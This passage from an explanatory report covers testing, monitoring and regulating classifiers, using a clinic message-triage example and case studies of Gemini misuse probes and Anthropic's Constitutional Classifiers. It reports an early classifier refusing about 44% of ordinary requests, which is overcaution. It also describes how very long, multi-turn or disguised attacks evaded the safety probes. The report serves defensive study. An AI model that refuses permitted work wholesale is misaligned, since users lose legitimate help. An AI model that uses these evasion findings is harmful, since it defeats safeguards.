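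The company reported these figures about its own product. In a clinic using the same design, a rare symptom might never produce a cluster of 30 messages. Examples written by a language model can also miss the features that made real inputs difficult, so a clinic that trained on them would still need to test on real voicemails.

### From a silent trial to full release

Even a good fresh test leaves out the software and people around the classifier. The clinic can add these gradually, starting with a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the classifier's output. Before the trial begins, the clinic writes down a minimum duration, a pass mark and a decision-maker for each stage.

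| Stage | Minimum duration | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial on all messages | 4 weeks | On web messages, the lead over the rule in detection is above 2 points at the lower end of its interval, with at most 400 false alarms a day | Head triage nurse |
| Live for 10% of web patients | 4 weeks | Nurses open urgent messages sooner than for other patients, with no unmanageable backlog | Medical director |
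| Live for 50% of web patients | 8 weeks | The same, with results reported separately for each language | Medical director |
| Live for all web patients | Until withdrawal | Monitoring continues | Medical director |

The numbers are only examples. A minimum duration stops the clinic from expanding the release after one good week. A named person at the clinic has to make the decision, so the developer can't approve its own product and a committee can't let the next stage begin by default.

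A silent trial can reveal faults that don't show up in a stored test set, such as an export that cuts off long messages, scores that arrive late, or far more flags on Monday mornings than the nurses can handle. To measure how many urgent messages the classifier misses, nurses must label a random sample that includes unflagged messages. If they find an urgent message that nobody has answered, they should record the label and then pass the message on immediately, which protects the patient without biasing the measurement.

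A silent trial can't show how nurses react to the flags. Nurses might start to ignore flags after too many false alarms, or pay less attention to unflagged messages. The small live stage tests this. The clinic randomly assigns each patient, with all their messages, to the classifier or the rule, and compares how soon nurses open the urgent messages in each group. About 390 urgent messages would go through the classifier in four weeks. At its tested rates, it would miss about 59 of them and the rule would have missed about 129, so patients in the classifier group would probably be safer than those in the rule group.

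Rare faults are hard to find in a small stage. At 10% of web traffic, the classifier would handle 19,600 messages in four weeks. A fault that affects one message in 10,000 would have a 14% chance of not appearing in that time. Extending the stage to eight weeks would lower that chance to 2% but delay the benefit to everyone else.

### Monitoring with few labels

After release, the most direct check is to keep labelling a random sample. Suppose the nurses label 1,000 web messages a week, which takes about eight hours. About 20 will be urgent. If the classifier catches 17 of them, its detection rate that week could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

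Small samples make this check slow. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 85% to 75%, the clinic needs about 90 labelled urgent messages, which take four and a half weeks to collect. If detection did fall that far, the classifier would miss about 440 more urgent messages than expected in that time.

Priye and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and tracked two signals. When they turned a small share of confident, correct answers into errors (a severity of 2.5%), the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The system has already given many wrong answers by the time such a monitor raises an alarm.

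#### Changes in the scores

A monitor can respond faster if it doesn't wait for labels. Leong tested one that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores. It raises an alarm if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic exceeds a limit. This statistic is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of the two sets that fall at or below that score.

Leong ran the monitor 800 times with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. It raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 runs it also raised one before the shift began or on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of 40 messages after the shift.

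Detection was that fast partly because the test was easy. Each stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores should have changed even if the classifier was working perfectly. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts came from the shifted set, those prompts had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor had at least an 80% chance of detecting the change.

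Ordinary variation in traffic can also cause false alarms. Leong set the limit using one source of harmless prompts, then tested the monitor on a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit with representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. This experiment used one classifier. The real rate could be higher, because some of Leong's main tests used the same prompts to set the limit and to check it.

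An alarm therefore means only that the scores have changed. During a flu season, the clinic's scores would rise because more messages were urgent, although the classifier might be as accurate as before. If the clinic changed its definition of urgency, the scores would stay the same while more of the predictions became wrong. Successful attacks are hard to notice for a similar reason. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added text that had fooled one of the classifiers. Most received scores like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

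#### The suitability filter

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) try to tell whether a classifier's accuracy has fallen on new, unlabelled data. They use labelled data from the original source to train a small model that predicts whether the classifier is right about each input, based on signals such as the classifier's highest probability and the difference between its scores for the top two classes. They then average these predictions over a set of inputs to estimate the classifier's accuracy on that set.

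The filter then compares the estimate for the user's data with the estimate for the original test set. It reports "suitable" only if the data are strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than an agreed margin $m$, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This prevents the filter from reporting "suitable" merely because the sample is too small to reveal a problem.

The researchers ran nearly 29,000 trials of the filter on satellite images from WILDS, with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of these trials, accuracy on the new images was more than 3 points lower, and the filter never marked those images as suitable. Many trials reused the same images and the same three models, so this is weaker evidence than 8,400 independent successes.

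The method depends on the small model being about as accurate on the new data as on the old. That can fail, because it uses the same kinds of confidence signals that Rabanser and Papernot found less reliable under shift. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of the new data to correct the margin:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy.

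Suppose the clinic allows accuracy to fall by up to 3 points. On the lab set, estimated accuracy is 94% and true accuracy is 93.5%, an overestimate of 0.5 points. On a labelled sample of real messages, estimated accuracy is 95% and true accuracy is 89.6%, an overestimate of 5.4 points. The corrected margin is 3 + 0.5 − 5.4 = −1.9 points, so the classifier passes the filter only if its estimated accuracy is at least 1.9 points higher on real messages than on the lab set. It is only 1 point higher, so the classifier fails. Without the correction, it would have passed despite a true fall of 3.9 points.

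Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the clinic. If detection on web messages fell from 85% to 50% and the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 4%, the classifier would miss 49 more urgent messages a day, but its overall accuracy would rise slightly. Pouget and colleagues think the framework could work with other measures, but they tested it only with accuracy. They designed the filter for covariate shift, not label shift, and they assume that users supply honest, representative data.

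Repeating the test increases the chance of at least one mistake. If accuracy stayed just below the acceptable level and the clinic ran 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false "suitable" result, the chance of at least one false result during the year would be 93%. The clinic can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test.

#### Whether the decision is still right

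A classifier's results can get worse while it remains the best choice. Suppose the share of urgent messages doubles to 4% in winter and all detection and false-positive rates stay the same. The cost of the split system rises from 2,531 to about 4,620 a day, but the cost of the rule alone rises from 3,794 to about 7,290. The split system's advantage therefore grows from 1,263 to about 2,670 a day.

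Monitoring for drops in performance can also miss improvements. If a new version of the transcription software made voicemail transcripts much clearer, no alarm would sound, but the clinic might do better by using the classifier for voicemail as well.

Zheng and colleagues propose monitoring this directly with a test that randomly splits a window of recent data in half. The test uses one half to find the best available alternative to the current decision and the other to measure how much better that alternative is. It raises an alarm only when strong evidence shows that the difference exceeds the organisation's tolerance. Using separate halves matters for the same reason as confirming a scope on new messages.

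Zheng and colleagues tested this on problems such as dividing a city into police zones, where the data for calculating the loss arrive automatically. At the clinic, the loss depends on which messages were truly urgent, so the test would need labels. With 1,000 labels a week, the clinic could reasonably run it every few months.

### Withdrawal triggers and the fallback

Before release, the clinic should write down which results will make it stop using the classifier. Otherwise, people who have spent months installing the system may find reasons to wait for one more week of data. For the split system, the list might look like this:

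| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of web messages have no score for 15 minutes | The software sends web messages to the keyword rule | Automatic |
| The classifier caught fewer than 75 of the last 100 urgent web messages in the random sample | Web messages return to the rule within a day | Medical director |
| The classifier misses a message and the patient comes to serious harm | Staff review the case the same day and look for similar misses | Medical director |
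| The score monitor raises an alarm, or daily web flags stay outside the range 330–600 for three days | Staff check the software and label extra messages, while nurses read anything that either system flags | Head triage nurse |
| Someone changes the portal, the model or the definition of urgency | The classifier returns to a silent trial until it passes a new test | Medical director |

The clinic can calculate how likely a numerical trigger is to make it withdraw the classifier. If the detection rate is still 85%, there is about a 0.3% chance that the classifier will catch fewer than 75 of 100 urgent messages. If the rate has fallen to 67%, the same as the rule's, the chance is about 95%. The trigger is less reliable for smaller falls. If the true rate is 75%, which is still better than the rule's, the clinic would withdraw the classifier a little under half the time.

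Withdrawing a classifier that still works also does harm. Returning web messages to the keyword rule would cause about 25 more misses a day, or 350 over two weeks. An alarm from the score monitor therefore leads to an investigation, not immediate withdrawal. A clinic that withdrew its classifier after every false alarm could lose most of the benefit.

The fallback also has to be ready. The clinic should keep the keyword rule running silently on web messages, update its list of phrases, and practise switching to it every few months. If the clinic stops maintaining the rule and then has to withdraw the classifier, all 140 urgent web messages a day will wait in the same queue as the routine ones.

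## What laws and regulators require before release

If the law treats the classifier as a high-risk AI system or a medical device, the developer has to satisfy outside rules as well as the clinic's own pass marks. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets binding requirements for testing, data and accuracy, but they do not apply yet. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published recommendations. Passing a robustness check would not excuse failing a realistic test under either the Act or the recommendations, but neither specifies how good the realistic result has to be.

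### Testing, data and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic, is a deployer. The duties below apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices and some systems used in fields such as recruitment and credit scoring.

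*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it chose in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A flip rate alone would hardly suit a classifier meant to find urgent messages.

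Article 9 of the Act says that testing "may include" testing in real-world conditions, which means trials in live use, governed by Article 60. Running a classifier on stored, labelled messages is a different kind of test, and the Act regulates the data for it separately. The wording of Article 9 therefore does not show that testing on realistic data is optional.

*Article 10* of the European Commission's July text requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, to the extent that the purpose requires. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and identify any gaps that prevent compliance. If the intended purpose includes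 voicemail, a lab set without voicemail has such a gap.

Article 10 allows a provider to meet these standards with a combination of data sets. An artificial set in which half the messages are urgent is useful for finding faults but would not be enough by itself. A developer could keep that set and add a random sample of real messages to represent the clinic.

*Article 15* (European Commission copy, April 2026) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people or other systems. It must also resist attacks, such as inputs designed to cause a mistake.

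Robustness in this sense covers much more than an invariance test measures. Transcription software is another system whose errors reach the clinic's classifier, so the voicemail failure could count as poor robustness under Article 15 as well as poor accuracy. Passing the tests on typos and changed names would then meet only a small part of the developer's duty.

### Whether one result can offset another

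None of the three articles directly addresses offsetting, but most of their wording counts against it. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including the data and accuracy rules. The remaining risk must also be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, so good results on web messages could not make up for an unacceptable risk from missed voicemails. These requirements are closer to the gate rule than to a weighted sum.

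Paragraph 4 of Article 9 mentions "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures". A provider who wanted to offset one result against another would probably cite it, but the balance is between measures that fulfil the requirements. These measures can conflict. For example, training against adversarial attacks can lower a model's ordinary accuracy. On the most natural reading, a provider may trade some accuracy for robustness as long as both stay at an appropriate level.

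The EU AI Act does not say what level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity is appropriate. Article 15 leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could argue that a 70% detection rate is appropriate for a tool that only changes the order in which nurses read messages, and the text alone would not refute this.

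The three articles don't mention the incumbent either, which here is the clinic's keyword rule. Whether a classifier meets a legal minimum doesn't determine whether it does better than that rule, so a deployer still has to compare the classifier with the rule.

Once a classifier fails a realistic test, the risk is known, and Article 9 requires the provider to reduce it through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for the risk that remains, and give deployers the information they need. The provider could still release the classifier for a restricted purpose, such as typed messages only, but would have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a clinic running voicemail transcripts through it.

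### Dates and standards

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The general date had been 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A provider that plans to release a system before the new dates should check the grace period in Article 111(2), whose scope the Omnibus clarified.

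The new dates are fixed. An earlier proposal would have made them depend on when technical standards became available, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that legislators dropped it. So providers may have to comply before the standards are complete.

Harmonised standards could turn "appropriate" into something a developer can test. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects on which it has requested standards. That fits the view that the two are separate duties, although a list of standards is weak evidence of what the law means.

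The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it mainly to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it becomes applicable as a harmonised standard. In September 2026, Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, still showed the standards on risk management and on a trustworthiness framework as under development. A provider can therefore get official help with its procedures well before it can look up a method for deciding whether 70% detection is enough.

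To speed up the work, the standards bodies can let a draft skip the final vote if the consultation on it has a positive result, under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafters deal with any comments in the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

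### FDA guidance on medical devices

The most relevant American document is FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which sets out what a company should submit when it asks to market a device that uses AI. In July 2026, FDA still labelled it as a draft and "not for implementation". Even if FDA finalised it, a company could use another approach that satisfies the law instead of following its recommendations.

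The draft is much more specific than the AI Act about test data. Under the draft, developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. One site is generally not enough to show that data are representative, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Companies should clean or filter test data only in ways that match what the finished device will do with real inputs. Anyone who uses synthetic data has to explain how they made it and why it suits the purpose.

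FDA also recommends that companies set success criteria in advance and justify them clinically. Companies should report results by subgroup, such as by age, sex, race, disease type, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. Poor performance in one group could make a device unsafe for that group and narrow the population for which the company may market it. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs a large enough sample to support that claim statistically. For other subgroups, it should include enough patients for the results to be meaningful.

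The draft's section on what a validation should contain has one sentence about robustness. Companies should "also" assess robustness to foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. Under the draft, a robustness check therefore supplements a test on independent, representative data and cannot replace it.

The draft comes closer than the AI Act to comparing a device with the system already in use. For devices that assist a person, it suggests checking whether the user does at least as well with the new device as alone or with another device. Under the 510(k), a common route to market, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The older device does not have to use AI, but it also need not be the system that a particular hospital uses, so clearance would not show whether the clinic should retire its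 keyword rule.

FDA finalised its separate guidance on changes after release, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Such a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected effects, as Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the company can make those changes without a new marketing submission, according to Fox in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*.

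A developer could use a plan to specify how it will retrain a classifier on new transcripts and what test the new version must pass. Such a plan makes later repairs quicker, but it doesn't justify approving a first version that does badly on the inputs it will receive at launch.

The draft recommends a monitoring plan to detect changes in performance. A company may include this plan in its submission to reduce uncertainty. The law already requires reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault but not an error rate.

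### Whether compliance records show performance

In a recent dispute over that last distinction, Lin and colleagues argue that people often wrongly treat records collected for regulators as evidence of how well systems perform. One of their examples is US crash reports for automated cars. Several reports can describe the same crash, companies differ in how much they know about crashes, and the reports do not include the distance driven. A company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

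The same mistake is easy to make with a message classifier. Suppose one clinic reports 6 missed urgent messages in a month and another reports 12, but the second received four times as many urgent messages. The second clinic's reported miss rate is then half the first's. Even these rates can't be compared if the first clinic searches for misses and the second waits for patients to complain.

Lin and colleagues are right about incident reports, but their criticism applies less well to the tests that Articles 9 and 10 require. Providers design those tests to measure performance for a stated purpose and must do this before release. Lin and colleagues are also mainly concerned with comparisons between systems. A valid test can show that a classifier misses too many urgent messages, even if it doesn't show how the classifier compares with a competitor's product.

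Lin and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to certificates and quality management records. A company can follow careful procedures and still produce a poor classifier, so following EN 18286 would not establish a detection rate. US practice partly separates procedures from performance, since FDA generally does not assess compliance with its quality system rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission. Lin and colleagues also point out that a system's operator usually has the best data about it and an interest in the conclusion. They don't dismiss a company's own tests for this reason, but they want the company to disclose its definitions, assumptions and data access so that others can check the result.

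Mukundan and colleagues argue that an accuracy score does not justify relying on a system unless the evidence covers the people, circumstances, period and way of working for which an organisation will use it. One of their examples is a program that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its close agreement with eye specialists supports using it to detect the disease in such photographs, but deciding whether it should guide referrals at a particular clinic requires further evidence.

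If they are right, "accuracy" in Article 15 means little unless someone states which population it was measured on. The clinic's classifier has detection rates ranging from 35% on voicemail to 92% on the lab set, and each is correct for its own population.

The Act partly answers this objection. Article 10 ties the test data to the intended purpose and setting, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that the Act has rules on measurement assumptions and the context of data. But the provider defines the intended purpose. A purpose as broad as "sorting patient messages" would let the provider declare 70% accuracy for everything, unless a regulator insisted that Article 13 required disclosing the voicemail result.

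One proposal is for an organisation to write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on. It would state the claim, the evidence for it, the limits of its use and what the organisation will do if the evidence fails, such as narrow the use or withdraw the claim. The document has no legal force, but a deployer could make it a condition of purchase. Before signing a contract, the clinic could ask for the detection rate on voicemail and the number of urgent voicemails used to calculate it.

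### The clinic under each regime

The clinic's developer has different obligations depending on how each regime classifies the product. Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems, but it is unclear whether a classifier for ordinary portal messages counts as one. If it does, the developer might claim an exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task, but Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* notes that the developer would have to document this assessment and that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU device law might instead make the classifier a medical device, and then the later date could apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission can limit the Act's application where other product laws have equivalent AI requirements. If the classifier is high-risk by either route, a 3% flip rate will not justify releasing it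 for all messages once the duties apply, because the lab data omitted voicemail and the realistic test has revealed a serious risk. A version limited to typed messages would have a much better case if it passed a new test. In the United States, FDA's recommendations apply only if the classifier's intended use makes it a medical device. The developer would then be wise to report results by channel and language from several sites, so even a good result at this clinic would probably not be enough for a marketing submission. If neither regime covers the product, the clinic has to demand the same evidence itself.

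## How the conflict was handled in four real systems

Three companies have faced versions of the clinic's problem in products meant for wide use. Google and Anthropic, which develop the language models Gemini and Claude, each found a serious weakness in a misuse detector before release. Google also tried an eye-screening system in Thai clinics, and Epic, an American medical-records software company, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis. The weaknesses of these two systems became clear only after they had reached clinics and hospitals.

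### Google's misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the guardrail probes in Shire and Kim's study, these classifiers use activations the language model already computes, so they take very little extra computation to run. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

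The researchers used nine test sets. Two contained ordinary prompts, short in one set and very long in the other. Two contained hard benign cases, which are harmless questions about security that resemble attacks. The other five contained attacks: short ones, very long ones, conversations of several turns, short attacks altered by known methods, and attacks that a language model had newly disguised.

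An existing design, the attention probe, missed 2.40% of the attacks altered by known methods but 87.88% of the very long ones. The researchers had trained it on short prompts and a few conversations.

The good result on altered attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because the same probe missed 9.98% of the short attacks when they were unaltered. The alterations made the attacks easier to catch, perhaps because they looked suspicious in themselves. If so, the check partly measured how well the probe recognises known types of alteration.

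The bad result follows from how an attention probe works. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request accounts for 84% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it accounts for about 0.6%, so the harmless text almost entirely determines the average.

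Gemini accepts prompts of that length, and the ordinary very long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. But the researchers assembled the very long inputs themselves instead of sampling them from live traffic. The test therefore covers inputs the probe could receive in use, but it doesn't show how often it would receive them or what real long attacks look like.

#### How the overall error stayed low

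Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates on the nine sets, a version of the weighting rule for expected cost. Their stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard benign cases. The two ordinary sets have a combined weight of 100, the five attack sets 25 and the two hard benign sets 4, so more than three quarters of the total weight falls on ordinary prompts.

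The attention probe wrongly flagged only 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and none of the very long ones. Its perfect score on very long ordinary prompts probably has the same cause as its failure on very long attacks, because it rarely flagged any very long input.

The published overall error was 3.53%, but the stated weights, applied to the published error rates, give about 7.3%. A weight of 2 for missed attacks gives 3.5% and also reproduces the published errors of other classifiers in the study, so the researchers probably used that weight. With that weight, catching every very long attack would lower the probe's overall error by only 1.5 points. A probe that never flagged anything would have an error of only 8.8%.

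Ordinary prompts should get a large weight because attacks are rare, as urgent messages are at the clinic. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and a classifier detected 90% of attacks, one in 34 of its flags would be a real attack at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and one in 112 at a rate of 1%.

The average is weak because it treats very long attacks as one category among five. An attacker who discovered that very long attacks worked could send only those, and the probe would miss 88% of them.

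#### Three ways to repair the probe

One repair was a new probe, called MultiMax, in which each part takes its highest token score instead of an average. The probe adds these scores together, so harmless text can't dilute the result. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of very long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.76% of very long ordinary prompts.

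The researchers selected a compromise design for further experiments. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents distant text from affecting a window's average.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that resembled MultiMax and had an overall error of 2.53%.

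More representative training data also worked. After training on very long inputs, the original attention probe missed only 1.34% of very long attacks. Training cost rose 22-fold, because the activations for such long inputs don't fit in the processors' memory.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, very long ordinary | Missed, known alterations | Missed, very long | Missed, several turns | Missed, newly disguised | Overall error |
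|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.40% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on very long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 3.33% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to detect attacks | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

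The original probe and the selected one are almost identical on known alterations, at 2.40% and 2.41%. That check alone would have given no reason to prefer the selected probe, which also works on very long inputs. However, the repair raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.3% to 0.7%.

#### The cascade and what remained

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, had the lowest error of any single classifier, but a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers therefore combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone. The researchers estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly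 a fiftieth of its cost.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. Most of the confidence intervals for different cascades overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the order. The evidence that the selected probe beats the original attention probe is much stronger. The team trained each design 100 times from different random seeds, then resampled the results to simulate repeating the whole selection. The selected probe beat the original more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

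These comparisons account for random variation in training but not for the choice of test data. The intervals for the probes would be just as narrow if real long attacks looked nothing like the ones assembled for testing.

The new design hardly helped with newly disguised attacks. The selected probe still missed 42% of them, as well as 26% of attacks spread over several turns. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They examined only what users send, so a detector that also checked Gemini's replies might catch some of these attacks.

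Google nevertheless put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed this deployment. The published error rates come from the test sets, not the live system. The decision is easier to defend if the probes add to existing safeguards rather than replace any, because an extra detector that misses 42% of disguised attacks still catches the rest. False alarms are then the main drawback, which fits the large weight the researchers gave them.

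### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's early misuse detector, by contrast, withstood attacks but refused a large share of ordinary requests. The detector consists of classifiers that check users' messages to Claude and its replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

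*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that the researchers paid outside testers to try to defeat. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had deliberately put robustness first, and they describe the refusal rate as impractically high.

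This realistic test needed almost no labels, because dangerous requests are so rare that the share of requests refused nearly equals the false-positive rate. Even if one in a hundred Claude.ai requests had been dangerous, the prototype would have refused more than 43% of the harmless ones. The rarity of dangerous requests also makes the share refused almost useless for estimating the detection rate.

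#### What Anthropic changed

Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects so that the training data included more harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. They also reset the thresholds and used more kinds of altered training examples. To reduce computation, they built the classifiers from a smaller model.

The improved version, with rules on the same four kinds of weapon, refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Another version, with rules on chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. Its narrower rules are one likely reason the figure was lower, so the new training method probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 44% to 0.38 points.

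Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, states that the 0.38-point increase was not statistically significant, but the true increase could still be above zero. An increase of 0.38 points is 19 conversations in the sample, or 3,800 in every million.

More seriously, the two favourable results came from different systems. The outside testers had attacked the prototype, but the acceptable refusal rates came from later versions they had never attacked. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the old attacks against the improved version with encouraging results, but they caution that those attacks weren't designed to beat it. A developer who changes a classifier to do better on either the robustness check or the realistic test has to repeat the other one.

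#### Later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a later Anthropic system on production traffic and had people attack each one.

| Version | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which checks requests and replies separately | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with the request | 0.038% | 150 |
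| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade system, a cascade that starts with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the production-grade system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system refuses about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage cascade but uses an eighth as much compute. It also did best against the human testers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute.

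Most of the fall in refusals since 2025 did not come from these new designs. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the previous generation, it already refused only 0.073%. They had set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This stricter limit probably explains part of the drop from 0.38%, though the model, the rules and the traffic had also changed. The new designs mainly improved resistance to attacks at a similar refusal rate, and then did so with much less computation.

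The researchers measured the production-grade system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, a silent trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They conclude that such systems are ready for production.

Anthropic's standard for an acceptable result also changed. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues cited a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals and a 23.7% increase in inference compute as evidence that their classifiers were viable. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that nearly the same figures had limited the system's viability. How many refusals are acceptable depends on what the safeguard prevents and on whether a better one is available, as one was by 2026.

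### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has a national programme in which nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists check the photographs for signs of damage, but it has far too few specialists. Google developed a classifier that grades the photographs within minutes.

The earlier evidence was strong and came from the right country. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the classifier on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*. It detected 97% of cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders detected 74%. Its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 2% for the graders.

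However, all of those photographs were clear enough to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed the system in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils often stayed too small for a good picture. Slow internet connections also delayed results, so nurses had to wait while other patients queued.

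Rejecting a photograph is a form of selective prediction, and it is sensible when the system would otherwise have to guess. But under the original study rules, a patient whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital on another day, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need referral, the system rejects the photographs of 21% of patients regardless of their health, and it grades the other 790 with the same error rates as in the earlier test.

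| | Patients who need referral and get it | Patients referred unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs gradable | 97 | 36 |
| 21% rejected, all of them referred | 98 | 217 |
| 21% rejected, none of whom sees a specialist | 77 | 28 |

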